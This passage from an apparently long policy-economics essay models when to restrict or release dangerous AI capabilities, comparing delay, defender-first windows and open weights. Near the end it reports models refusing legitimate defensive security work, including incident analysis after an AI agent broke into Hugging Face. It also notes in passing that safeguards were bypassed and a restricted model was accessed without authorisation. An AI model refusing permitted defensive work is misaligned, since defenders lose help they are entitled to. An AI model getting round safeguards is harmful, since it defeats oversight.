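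A patch in *BountyBench* succeeds if the exploit stops working and the software still passes its tests. In practice, someone then has to check that the patch doesn't break anything else, adapt it for older versions, schedule a release and get customers to install it. In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) argues that these later steps account for most of the cost. He knows of no published breakdown that would confirm this, and accepts that his argument fails if writing patches is the main expense.

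Organisations were falling behind even before Mythos Preview existed, according to data he cites from Verizon. In 2025, they fully fixed 26% of the flaws the US government listed as already being exploited by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43, and their number of cases grew by 78%.

Software makers' own repair times have changed less. *SoK* (2026) examines 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to software makers and gives them 120 days to respond. The median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, just under the deadline, so it may reflect the deadline more than the effort required. Google's Chrome team fixed flaws in a median of 16 to 26 days when the reports credited an AI system, faster than for other reports. But when researchers sent reports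 in bulk to outside maintainers, only 5% to 26% led to a fix, and the share was similar before language models.

Small differences in speed between attackers and defenders can have large effects. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) defines the period of exposure as the time needed to fix a flaw minus the time attackers need to build an exploit. If a fix takes 60 days and an exploit takes 50, users are exposed for 10 days. If AI halves the exploit time and cuts the fix time by a quarter, exposure doubles to 20 days. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds that even an equal speed-up on both sides can change the balance, because it can shift the defenders' bottleneck from patching flaws to finding them.

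Sistany also gives a reason to expect the ratio to rise as defenders make progress. Organisations tend to start with the flaws that are cheapest to fix, leaving those that need changes to a system's basic design, which are often the most useful to attackers. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the ratio instead falls as defenders find more flaws, because every flaw has the same cost. A forecast of how a delay will change the ratio should therefore use the cost of the next repairs, which may be much higher than the average cost so far.

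### Biological countermeasures

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but the difference between the cost of defending against a first attack and the cost of defending against each further one matters here too. Suppose each attack costs $1 million to prepare. If defenders need a new $500 million vaccine for every pathogen, they spend 500 times as much as the attacker each time. A $1 billion stockpile of reusable respirators costs more at first. But if it protects against any airborne pathogen and needs only $500,000 of new filters after each attack, defenders spend half as much as the attacker on each further attack.

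With such a defence, the main benefit of a delay is time to build and distribute the stockpile before the first attack. Early production may do little to lower the price, because respirators are an established product. A manufacturer that has made 10 million and makes another 2 million during the delay raises its cumulative output by 20%. At a learning rate of 20%, this reduces the unit cost by about 6%.

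## What is lost while a capability is held back, and when should the delay end?

A restriction also keeps ordinary users from the model's benefits, so each extra month of delay is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes. This condition usually becomes harder to meet as the delay goes on.

### Benefits that come late and benefits that never come

Some benefits lose little value by arriving late. Suppose a model would help a company design a better battery, with a one-time benefit of $100 billion. At a discount rate of 3% a year, getting the design a month later costs about $0.25 billion. But if the model would also help doctors save 200 lives a month, releasing it later cannot save the patients who die during the delay. At $10 million a life, a common figure in American economics, the lives lost in a month are worth $2 billion.

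Most everyday uses resemble the treatment more than the battery, since an office that goes without a tool in March can't make up the lost use in April. A one-month delay can also lose more than the first month's benefit if people take time to learn what a model is good for. Suppose the model's benefits start at $2 billion a month and grow by 3% a month until a better model replaces it in four years. If the delay pushes all of that growth back by a month, users lose the last and largest month, worth about $8 billion, but they lose much less if they quickly catch up to where they would have been without the delay.

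Restrictions may also prevent some inventions entirely. Gans (2024), who studies how fast society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of manufacturers' liability. An analyst who treated those lost inventions as only delayed would understate the loss.

Lost benefits to defenders should count only once. For example, a delay may prevent hospitals from using an AI model to repair their software. If the estimate of how the delay changes risk already includes that effect, the lost benefits should not include it again.

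The loss also depends on how much the restriction blocks. A total hold denies every user all of the capability's benefits. A developer that offers supervised access and refuses only dangerous requests may preserve most of those benefits, although some legitimate virologists will still lose them.

### The break-even rule

Let D be the damage from a catastrophe, ΔP the amount by which one more month of delay lowers its probability, and b the benefit that people lose in that month. Waiting is worthwhile as long as:

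D × ΔP > b

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, another month of delay would lower its probability by 0.1 percentage points, and the model would bring benefits of $2 billion a month. The delay would prevent $1 billion of expected harm but forgo $2 billion of benefits, so the developer should release the model. Waiting would break even if it lowered the probability by 0.2 points. If supervised access preserved 80% of the benefits and still lowered the probability by 0.1 points, the restriction would cost $0.4 billion a month and be worth keeping.

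ΔP should include only the reduction in risk that the delay causes. In the earlier example, a year's delay lowered the risk by 1.4 percentage points if defenders improved whether or not attackers had the capability, and by 8.6 points if defenders improved only until attackers got it. With $1 trillion at stake, the delay prevents $14 billion of expected harm in the first case and $86 billion in the second, while the lost benefits are $24 billion in both. A government that wrongly assumed defenders would stop improving on the day of release could therefore keep a restriction that does more harm than good.

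A learning curve that flattens determines when the delay should end. Suppose the first months of waiting lower the risk at a rate of 0.5 points a month, and this rate shrinks exponentially with a time constant τ of 12 months. The best length of delay is then:

t* = τ·ln(D × initial monthly fall / b) = 12·ln(5/2) ≈ 11 months

| Months of delay | Harm prevented by one more month | Total harm prevented | Total benefits lost | Net gain |
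|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.0 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 6 | $3.0 billion | $24 billion | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| 11 | $2.0 billion | $36 billion | $22 billion | $14 billion |
| 24 | $0.7 billion | $52 billion | $48 billion | $4 billion |
| 36 | $0.2 billion | $57 billion | $72 billion | −$15 billion |

A two-year delay is still better than none in this example, but it is worse than a one-year delay. An official who asked only whether the whole delay was better than none would continue it for too long.

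Under this formula, making a catastrophe ten times as costly lengthens the best delay by about 28 months, not tenfold. If $0.5 billion of the monthly benefit came from defenders' own use of the model, and the risk estimate already included it, the cost of waiting would be $1.5 billion a month and the best delay would be 14 months. Counting that benefit twice would end the delay three months too early. If supervised access lowered the cost of waiting to $0.4 billion a month, it could continue for about 30 months.

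Applying the rule one month at a time can end the delay too early if defenders start slowly. If they spend the first three months hiring staff, those months cost $6 billion and prevent nothing, so under the rule the delay would end immediately. But waiting all 14 months, including the three spent hiring, produces a net gain of $8 billion. The comparison therefore has to cover the whole period that a decision makes possible.

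### When waiting is dangerous too

The break-even rule has a close relative for systems that would also protect people. Suppose a very capable AI system would end other threats to humanity if it were safe, and destroy humanity if it were not. Let p(t) be the chance that the system is safe if people deploy it at time t, and let m be the yearly background risk of extinction from everything else. The chance of a good outcome is p(t)·e^(−mt), which is highest when:

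p′(t)/p(t) = m

Waiting is worthwhile until the yearly relative gain in the chance of safe deployment falls to the level of the yearly background risk. Suppose the system is 20% likely to be catastrophic today, and safety research cuts this risk by a tenth of its current level each year. In the first year the chance of safety rises from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, waiting is worthwhile for about 29 years, until the risk from deployment is about 0.9%. If the background risk is 1% a year, waiting is worthwhile for only about 8 years, and the system is still almost 9% likely to be catastrophic at deployment.

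Bostrom's 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mentions this rule in a survey of earlier models. His own calculations use a much larger background risk because he counts only people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average, which corresponds to a 2.5% yearly risk of death. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for an average of 1,400 more years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy at any risk of catastrophe below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than 40 years. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%.

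The table gives his best waiting times when people can delay the launch, without discounting or any improvement in the quality of life.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
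| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom calculates a best delay of 8 months, compared with 29 years in the model that maximises humanity's chance of survival. Nearly all of the difference comes from whose survival each model counts. In Bostrom's calculation, a person who dies of old age while waiting loses everything, but for someone who also cares about future generations, humanity has survived and can still launch a safer system later.

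Counting only existing people has uncomfortable results. For example, launching with a 96% chance of killing everyone would still raise average life expectancy. Bostrom leaves future people to later work and says the best date overall would depend on factors he doesn't cover. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly supporting a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. That reading fits the low-risk cases in the table better than the high-risk ones, where the best choice is to wait years.

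Bostrom also considers when during development a pause would do the most good. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, and then to slow down as they solve the easier problems. In one scenario, the risk is 50% today and the system is five years away. The risk falls by 5% a year until the system exists, then by 70% a year for 0.3 years and by 25% a year for one more year, before progress slows again. The best pause is 1.3 years, which is how long the fast progress lasts. If people could also build the system sooner, the best plan would be to build it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

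If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, it is better to base the launch date on their results than to fix it in advance. In one of his scenarios, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, with a slightly higher risk at launch. Expected welfare improves in both because people launch early when tests go well and wait when they go badly. This benefit depends on decision-makers being willing to act on the results.

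Bostrom warns that real pauses could also fail in ways his equations leave out. If a pause comes too early, people may refuse another when it would help. A pause could also push research into military programmes, or let hardware improve so much that AI advances in a dangerous burst when the pause ends.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, society chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a yearly risk of extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. If the yearly risk is 1%, running the AI for another year therefore brings an expected loss of 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, and a gain of 10%. If the risk is 2%, the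 expected loss is 12%, so society should never switch the AI on.

As people get richer, v rises, and they should stop when:

v = g/δ

How soon society stops the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists represent this with γ, the curvature of the utility function relating consumption to well-being. At γ = 1 and δ = 1%, society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times as rich and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, it stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. At γ = 3, it stops after 2.4 years.

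The result changes so much because well-being has an upper limit when γ is greater than 1. On the scale Jones uses for γ = 2, an average American's well-being is 6 today and could never exceed 7, even with infinite wealth. Since they could gain at most 1, risking the 6 they already have is a poor bet unless the risk is small.

In a fuller version of the model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking if the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year.

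| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Immediate infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Halving the death rate is worth far more than infinite wealth when γ is 2 or 3, because the benefit of longer life isn't capped in the way the benefit of wealth is. Jones is therefore much more cautious about gambling for wealth than for longer life, which explains much of his apparent disagreement with Bostrom. Bostrom allows for diminishing returns in some of his calculations, but he applies them to years of life and uses a mild curvature value of 0.26.

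Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. When Jones lowers the discount rate for γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If the AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because everyone in that future would live longer. Giving weight to future people therefore favours delay only if they would be about as well off without the AI, or could still get its benefits later.

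Jones models a choice between adopting the AI and never adopting it, so his thresholds are not estimates of what a delay is worth. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths should accept less risk than his thresholds allow.

Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds a six-month pause to the model. The pause lowers the AI's yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, but delays growth of 30% a year. It improves welfare only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. The gain is at most 3.3% of the value of the future, and some of the losses are around 0.4%. High curvature makes the pause less attractive because society would run the AI only briefly, so lowering the yearly risk reduces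 the total risk by less. Houlden also calculated the best length of a pause, but in 2025 he corrected a coding error that had made the calculation miss some worthwhile pauses.

### Adopting slowly what cannot be undone

Caution can be justified even when people are neutral about risk. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes this assumption and still finds that the best policy is often to wait for decades. The new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have harmful uses. If it does, some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

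In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever come. If one does, it takes 20 years on average, and half the industries using the technology are then stuck with it, suffering damage of one to five times their output. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one will ever come, to about 8% after 20 years. Industries should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with the least dangerous industries. If the technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60.

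Faster progress slows adoption here because a better technology also does more damage when people misuse it. Growth also makes the distant future a larger part of the total, so waiting a few years gives up relatively little of it. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster progress instead justifies faster adoption in industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

Most of the delay comes from the risk that some industries could not switch back to the old technology. If every industry could, each should adopt the new one as soon as it was more productive. With 2.6% growth, the paper's equations give full adoption in about 22 years if only a tenth of industries could not switch back, instead of about 40. For AI, this is a reason to treat supervised access differently from publishing a model's weights, which nobody can undo.

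The long waits also depend on the example's assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so almost nothing is lost by waiting at first. If the new technology were already 30% more productive, some of the safest industries should adopt it immediately. An AI model that doctors could use tomorrow would be closer to this second case.

The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might reveal harms sooner, or might create them. If harms appear only through use, a complete hold delays learning about them as well as the benefits, and a small trial that can be stopped is better. They consider one such compromise, a "regulatory sandbox" that lets low-damage industries use the technology freely and bars the most dangerous uses until a set date.

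### Counting the cost of delay in drug approval

Economists have more evidence on what is lost by delaying medicines than by delaying AI. In 1962 the United States began requiring companies to prove to the Food and Drug Administration that new drugs were effective as well as safe. According to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021), Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this requirement had reduced the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16. He based the estimate on a projection of how many drugs would have been introduced without the requirement.

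If the drugs the law kept off the market were useless, patients lost nothing. Peltzman tested this with the American Medical Association's ratings and found that drugs rated ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before it. He concluded that the law's net cost to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions. The weakness of this estimate is that nobody knows which diseases the missing drugs would have treated, or how well.

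Critics also thought Peltzman gave too little weight to the harm that regulation prevents. A 1977 essay from the Cato Institute argues that patients and doctors cannot judge drugs well on their own, and notes that manufacturers made bolder claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where the rules were looser. The best-known example of a delay that worked is thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of birth defects abroad. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, the United States largely escaped because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, withheld approval while she investigated reports of nerve damage. She acted under the older safety law, so the case supports checking drugs for harm but is little evidence for or against the 1962 requirement that Peltzman studied.

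Later economists could compare the benefits and harms of getting drugs to patients sooner more directly. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees in return for faster reviews. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs took away at most about 56,000. They deliberately made the second figure high by blaming the law for every drug that companies withdrew for safety reasons after it took effect, and by assuming that those drugs helped nobody. Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

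These estimates suggest that the FDA waited past the break-even point, but the gains and losses being compared rest on different kinds of evidence. Philipson and colleagues converted economic benefits into years of life gained, rather than counting patients who survived. Their safety estimate covers only withdrawn drugs, so it misses harm from drugs that stayed on sale. NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* notes that the evidence available on FDA policy would not be good enough to get a drug approved.

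The lost benefits are easier to identify for vaccines. Mulligan calculates what a six-month delay to a Covid-19 vaccine would cost the United States. With 500,000 deaths a year, a vaccine that prevents 90% of them, and a value of $2.1 million per death, the cost is $0.47 trillion, or about $78 billion a month. He uses $2.1 million because most victims were old or ill. At $9.8 million, his figure for an average American, the same deaths would cost $2.2 trillion. His other method adds the cost of closed businesses and schools to the cost of the deaths that would still occur, and gives $0.68 trillion to $2.05 trillion. Adding the two methods' results together would count many of the same benefits twice.

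Mulligan calculates the value of a vaccine already known to be 90% effective, but that knowledge came from trials that took up part of the waiting time. A fair estimate of the value of faster approval would use what regulators knew when they decided, including the chance that the vaccine would fail or cause harm. Similarly, if a withheld AI model later turns out to be harmless, that doesn't show that the delay was a mistake.

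People also change their behavior while a regulator decides. Mulligan notes that a fifth of American adults skipped or postponed treatment for serious health problems during the pandemic to avoid infection. He also cites research on OxyContin, an opioid painkiller whose manufacturer replaced it in 2010 with a version that was harder to abuse. Many users switched to heroin and illegal fentanyl, and the additional deaths far outnumbered any that the change prevented. Someone who cannot use a supervised AI model may similarly turn to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. The losses from a restriction then include the harm done with the replacement, as well as the benefits people lose by going without.

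## Which policy comes out best once it is asked who is delayed?

A restriction rarely delays everyone equally. An intelligence service might steal a withheld AI model within weeks, while a rural hospital waits for a legal product that its staff can run. Commey's 2026 paper builds a welfare model around this difference. It combines substitutes, defence, misuse and benefits in one sum to compare four ways of releasing a dangerous system.

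The model has three groups. *Sophisticated adversaries*, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if the developer withholds the system. *Opportunistic adversaries* attack only if a capable system is cheap and easy to get. *Distributed defenders* are the many maintainers, companies and public bodies that protect their own software and networks.

### How a restriction can favour attackers

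Under a restriction, sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λS a year, and defenders at a rate of λD. The average wait is 1/λ years, so Commey's baseline values of 0.95 for λS and 0.70 for λD give average waits of about 13 months for adversaries and 17 months for defenders. Each rate is the sum of the rates for separate routes. For example, theft at 0.25 a year, distillation at 0.30 and foreign releases at 0.40 would add up to 0.95.

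To compare the groups, the model counts the time each spends with the capability, giving later years less weight. A group that gets a substitute after T years and keeps it has e^(−ρT)/ρ discounted years of access. The average of e^(−ρT) over all possible waits is λ/(λ + ρ), so expected access is:

A = λ/(ρ(λ + ρ))

This rises with λ, so a restriction gives sophisticated adversaries more access than defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD. At the baseline discount rate of 35% a year, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90, a difference of about two months.

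That advantage is not enough to make release the better policy. If the developer published the system immediately, every group would get 2.86 discounted years of access. Defenders would gain 0.95 years, but sophisticated adversaries would gain 0.77. Opportunistic adversaries have almost no other way to get the capability, so they would gain nearly all of the 2.86. The right policy depends on how much harm or protection each group would produce with its extra time.

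Some evidence suggests that determined outsiders can get access quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that a group got into Mythos Preview in April, the month of its limited release, partly because one member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group had reportedly not used it for attacks. This single case shows that outsiders can get access this way, but it isn't enough to estimate a yearly rate.

### What release adds by a given date

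A government may care less about discounted years than about who will have the capability by a particular date. The probability that a group still lacks a substitute after t years of restriction is e^(−λt). If the system gives the group q units of useful capability, immediate release adds an expected q·e^(−λt) units by that date. The table shows this expected addition after one year for the baseline and two counterexamples from the paper.

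| Case | λS, λD | Usefulness to adversaries, defenders | Added for adversaries | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.95, 0.70 | 1.10, 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Defenders find substitutes faster | 0.2, 1.5 | 1, 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| System is far more useful for attack | 2, 0.5 | 5, 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

If the system is equally useful to both groups, the group that finds substitutes more slowly gains more from its release. In the first counterexample, that group is the adversaries, who gain 3.7 times as much as defenders. In the second, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but still gain more from release, because the system is five times as useful for attack as for defense.

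The choice of date can also reverse the answer. In the baseline, release adds more to adversaries at any date in the first seven months and more to defenders after that.

The case for release is stronger when adversaries would soon get the capability anyway, because a restriction then prevents less harm. Suppose damage is proportional to capability, and sophisticated adversaries with the system would do $10 billion of harm a year. Suppose also that release would leave society $7.5 billion a year worse off if those adversaries had no other way to get the capability. Release then becomes the better policy once λ/(λ + ρ) for these adversaries exceeds 0.75. At the baseline discount rate, this means λS above 1.05, or an average wait of less than about 11 months before they get the capability another way.

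Such a threshold doesn't always exist. If opportunistic misuse raised the yearly cost of release above $10 billion, restriction would be better no matter how quickly sophisticated adversaries found substitutes. Release would always be better if it were beneficial even when those adversaries had no substitutes. The threshold falls when wider access makes defenders more productive, provided that release also brings in more defenders.

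### Can selected defenders finish first?

Suppose a defender-first window lasts τ years. The selected defenders have a head start only if they put their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the yearly rate at which they finish. The chance that neither side has finished by time t is e^(−(μ+λS)t). Multiplying this by μ and adding it up from zero to τ gives the chance of success:

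P = μ/(μ + λS) · (1 − e^(−(μ+λS)τ))

| Length of window | Slow defenders, fast adversaries (μ = 0.5, λS = 4) | Baseline (μ = 2.5, λS = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3% | 18% |
| 6 months | 10% | 60% |
| 1 year | 11% | 70% |
| 2 years | 11% | 72% |

Slow defenders have at most a one-in-nine chance of success, even if the window never closes, because adversaries usually find a substitute first. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise their chance with a one-year window from 11% to 20%, but doubling the length of the window would add only about a tenth of a percentage point. Landolt and colleagues' release game doesn't include the risk that adversaries find a substitute early.

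At the baseline value of μ, defenders take just under five months on average. Data from Project Glasswing show that this rate is hard to estimate. In early data, maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw, which would make μ about 26. But that average covers only finished patches. By late May 2026, according to Anthropic, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, though many of those reports were recent.

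The formula also assumes that, until a substitute arrives, the chance of one arriving stays constant over time. If adversaries waited five months on average, about as long as GLM-5.3 took to follow Mythos Preview, λS would be 2.4 and a one-year window would succeed 51% of the time at the baseline μ. But a constant rate also gives them an 18% chance of getting a substitute in the first month. If the substitute arrived after exactly five months, the defenders would finish first 65% of the time. An analyst who can forecast the next open release should therefore use the expected date instead of a constant rate.

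Adversaries may also respond to the window. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search for flaws in the bank's software. The attacker hurries when he expects the bank to repair the flaws. In Commey's model, each group chooses its effort separately, so λS stays the same however fast defenders work.

### Four policies in one sum

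Commey ranks four policies:

- Under *controlled access*, the developer runs the system on its own servers or admits only approved users.
- Under a *defender-first window*, selected defenders start immediately, and the developer later publishes the weights with safeguards.
- With *safeguarded open weights*, the developer publishes immediately. Sophisticated adversaries remove the safeguards, but the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. They also make defenders 13% less effective.
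- With *minimally restricted open weights*, the developer publishes immediately and adds few safeguards.

The welfare of each policy is:

W = ∫e^(−ρt)·(b − h(Δ) − m) dt − I

Here b is the yearly benefit to ordinary users, m is the yearly harm from opportunistic misuse, and I is a one-time term for losses from being unable to recall the weights. The function h gives the harm from the capability gap Δ between sophisticated adversaries and defenders, and rises more steeply as the gap widens. Defenders narrow the gap more when more of them take part. The model sets defenders' reach at 0.18 under controlled access, 0.48 during the window and 1 after public release.

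The paper reports only the totals for the baseline. The table uses its equations to show what they consist of.

| Policy | Benefits | Harm from the capability gap | Opportunistic misuse | Irreversible loss and delay cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first, 1.72 years | 0.75 | −1.04 | −0.40 | −0.38 | −1.07 |
| Safeguarded open weights | 0.97 | −1.03 | −0.67 | −0.38 | −1.11 |
| Controlled access | 0.23 | −1.62 | −0.07 | 0 | −1.46 |
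| Minimally restricted open weights | 1.14 | −0.81 | −1.77 | −0.52 | −1.96 |

The defender-first window comes out slightly ahead of immediate safeguarded release because it postpones opportunistic misuse, which reduces harm by 0.27 but loses 0.22 in benefits. Postponing the irreversible loss reduces harm by another 0.17, but the separate penalty for delay cancels this. The window's advantage doesn't come from better protection against sophisticated adversaries. Harm from the capability gap is almost the same under both policies, because the early start for some defenders only makes up for the exclusion of others.

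The best window of 1.72 years is not a recommendation, as Commey himself notes, because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed. It also depends on the model not discounting the cost of delay, set at 0.1 per year, although it discounts the other costs and benefits. If the delay cost were discounted too, the best window would be the full two years.

A lower discount rate has the opposite effect. At 10% a year, with everything else unchanged, the best window in the equations is zero and immediate safeguarded release ranks first, mainly because postponing the irreversible loss is worth much less at that rate.

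### Why opportunistic misuse matters so much

Opportunistic misuse behaves like per-actor risk in this model, because the yearly harm m grows in proportion to the number of attackers whom public access enables. A safeguard therefore helps if it keeps out some of them, even if it fails against others. In the baseline, safeguards that an expert can remove in an afternoon are still worth having. They reduce losses from opportunistic misuse by 1.10, while weaker defence adds losses of 0.22 and lower benefits add 0.17.

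The model treats sophisticated adversaries as a single actor that either has the capability or doesn't, so delay helps against them only until the first adequate substitute arrives. It makes no difference how many other states or criminal groups get one after that. This resembles first-arrival risk, except that the harm continues each year instead of being determined all at once.

The best length of the window depends mostly on the amount of opportunistic misuse. The baseline sets misuse without safeguards at 0.62 a year. At 0.20, the best length is zero for most of the substitution rates Commey tried, and at 1.10 it is always the full two years.

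The strength of the safeguards is just as important. If they deterred 30% of opportunistic misuse instead of 62%, safeguarded open weights would score −1.68 and fall behind controlled access. Fasano and colleagues easily got past GLM-5.3's safeguards, which suggests that 62% may be too high for some models. But their tests measured attempts to get around the safeguards, and some amateurs may give up after the first refusal.

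### Results for 2,048 sets of assumptions

Commey also varied thirteen inputs together, including the substitution rates, the amount of misuse, the effectiveness of safeguards and the benefits of release. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of the 2,048 combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

The 43.6% is the proportion of the chosen combinations in which safeguarded release won. These shares are not probabilities, because nobody knows how likely each combination is. The share for controlled access depends heavily on the ranges used for the inputs. It falls to 7.7% with narrower ranges and rises to 32.3% with wider ones, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

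The results are more useful for showing which assumptions matter. The table compares the lowest and highest quarters of the range for four inputs.

| Input | Controlled access best, lowest quarter | Controlled access best, highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which adversaries find substitutes, relative to defenders | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of wider release | 31.5% | 6.5% |
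| Losses from failures of the controlled system | 25.8% | 12.7% |

Faster substitution weakens the case for control, as critics of restrictions argue. But the share for controlled access changes almost three times as much with the amount of opportunistic misuse, and twice as much with the benefits of release, as it does with the speed of substitution. Debating only how soon China or a criminal group will catch up therefore leaves out the inputs that matter most here.

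The median margin over the second-best policy is 0.227, but 118 of the defender-first window's 642 wins are by less than 0.01. The scans also fix the discount rate at 35%, so the shares don't reflect its effect on the best window.

### Shared releases and missing measurements

The model assumes that substitutes reach adversaries and defenders independently, but one public release can reach both on the same day, as GLM-5.3 did in August 2026. Suppose public releases account for all of the defenders' rate of 0.70 and reach both groups together, while theft and other private routes give adversaries an extra 0.25. The average waits don't change, but adversaries now spend only 0.18 discounted years with the capability while defenders lack it, compared with 0.45 if arrivals are independent. Controlled access then improves from −1.46 to −1.35, which isn't enough to change the baseline ranking.

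Even when everyone receives a model's weights at the same time, some may take longer to put them to use. Moonshot AI recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips, so a small hospital may be unable to use weights that a state can run immediately. In a separate test, Commey assumed that defenders and sophisticated adversaries received the published weights on the same day, but that each group could take up to nine months to use them effectively. Immediate safeguarded release beat the defender-first window only when defenders were ready before sophisticated adversaries.

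The model also leaves out ways that defence can help attackers. Ament and colleagues' attack on Firefox started from published security fixes, so wider defensive work can give attackers more fixes to work from until users install the updates.

Commey chose the baseline values to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data. He lists six quantities that nobody has measured:

1. how long sophisticated adversaries need to get an adequate substitute by any route;
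2. how much time and money different defenders need to get one that they can legally use;
3. how long it takes to turn access into tested protection that is actually in place;
4. how many attackers only easy public access would enable, and how much harm they would do;
5. how much extra defence comes from wider participation, and how the cost of turning a capability into protection compares with the cost of turning it into an attack;
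6. how often providers block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive material on their own systems.

AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months doesn't measure the first quantity, because it only compares release dates. The second probably varies enormously. HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* criticizes Glasswing for excluding small water utilities, rural electricity cooperatives and regional hospitals.

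The sixth has the best partial evidence. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that student teams made while defending live networks in a competition. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall and 43.8% of those about making systems more secure. They refused students who said they were authorised to do the work more often than those who didn't (21.8% compared with 11.6%). The models date from 2024, so current refusal rates may be quite different.

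A real incident in July 2026 showed the same problem. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company's staff wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. Commercial models refused requests that contained the attack code, so the staff used GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Commey points out that this one case doesn't show how often models refuse to help defenders, or how much GLM-5.2 contributed to the result.

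### The case for restriction

A supporter of restriction can accept that states will find substitutes and still want to keep the system from amateurs. Release gives opportunistic adversaries nearly the whole capability at once, and nobody can recall the weights if the harm is larger than expected. Controlled access comes out best in the model when misuse is severe and sophisticated adversaries are slow. A developer can also relax a restriction once it knows more about the misuse that followed earlier releases.

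The baseline may also understate what controlled access could do, because it lets few defenders take part. Commey doesn't rank a policy in which the selected defenders keep their access permanently and the developer never publishes the weights. If the delay cost continues at 0.1 a year and is discounted like the others, this policy scores −0.95 under the model's equations, better than all four ranked policies.

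Lawfare describes a similar strategy called *differential access*, which combines limits on attackers with active help for defenders, including money and trained staff. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is a step in this direction, since it lets approved security professionals use Anthropic's models without some of the usual safeguards. The −0.95 depends on reaching almost half of the possible defensive effort and putting protection in place within about five months on average. Glasswing's open-source work has fallen far short of that.

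### The case for release

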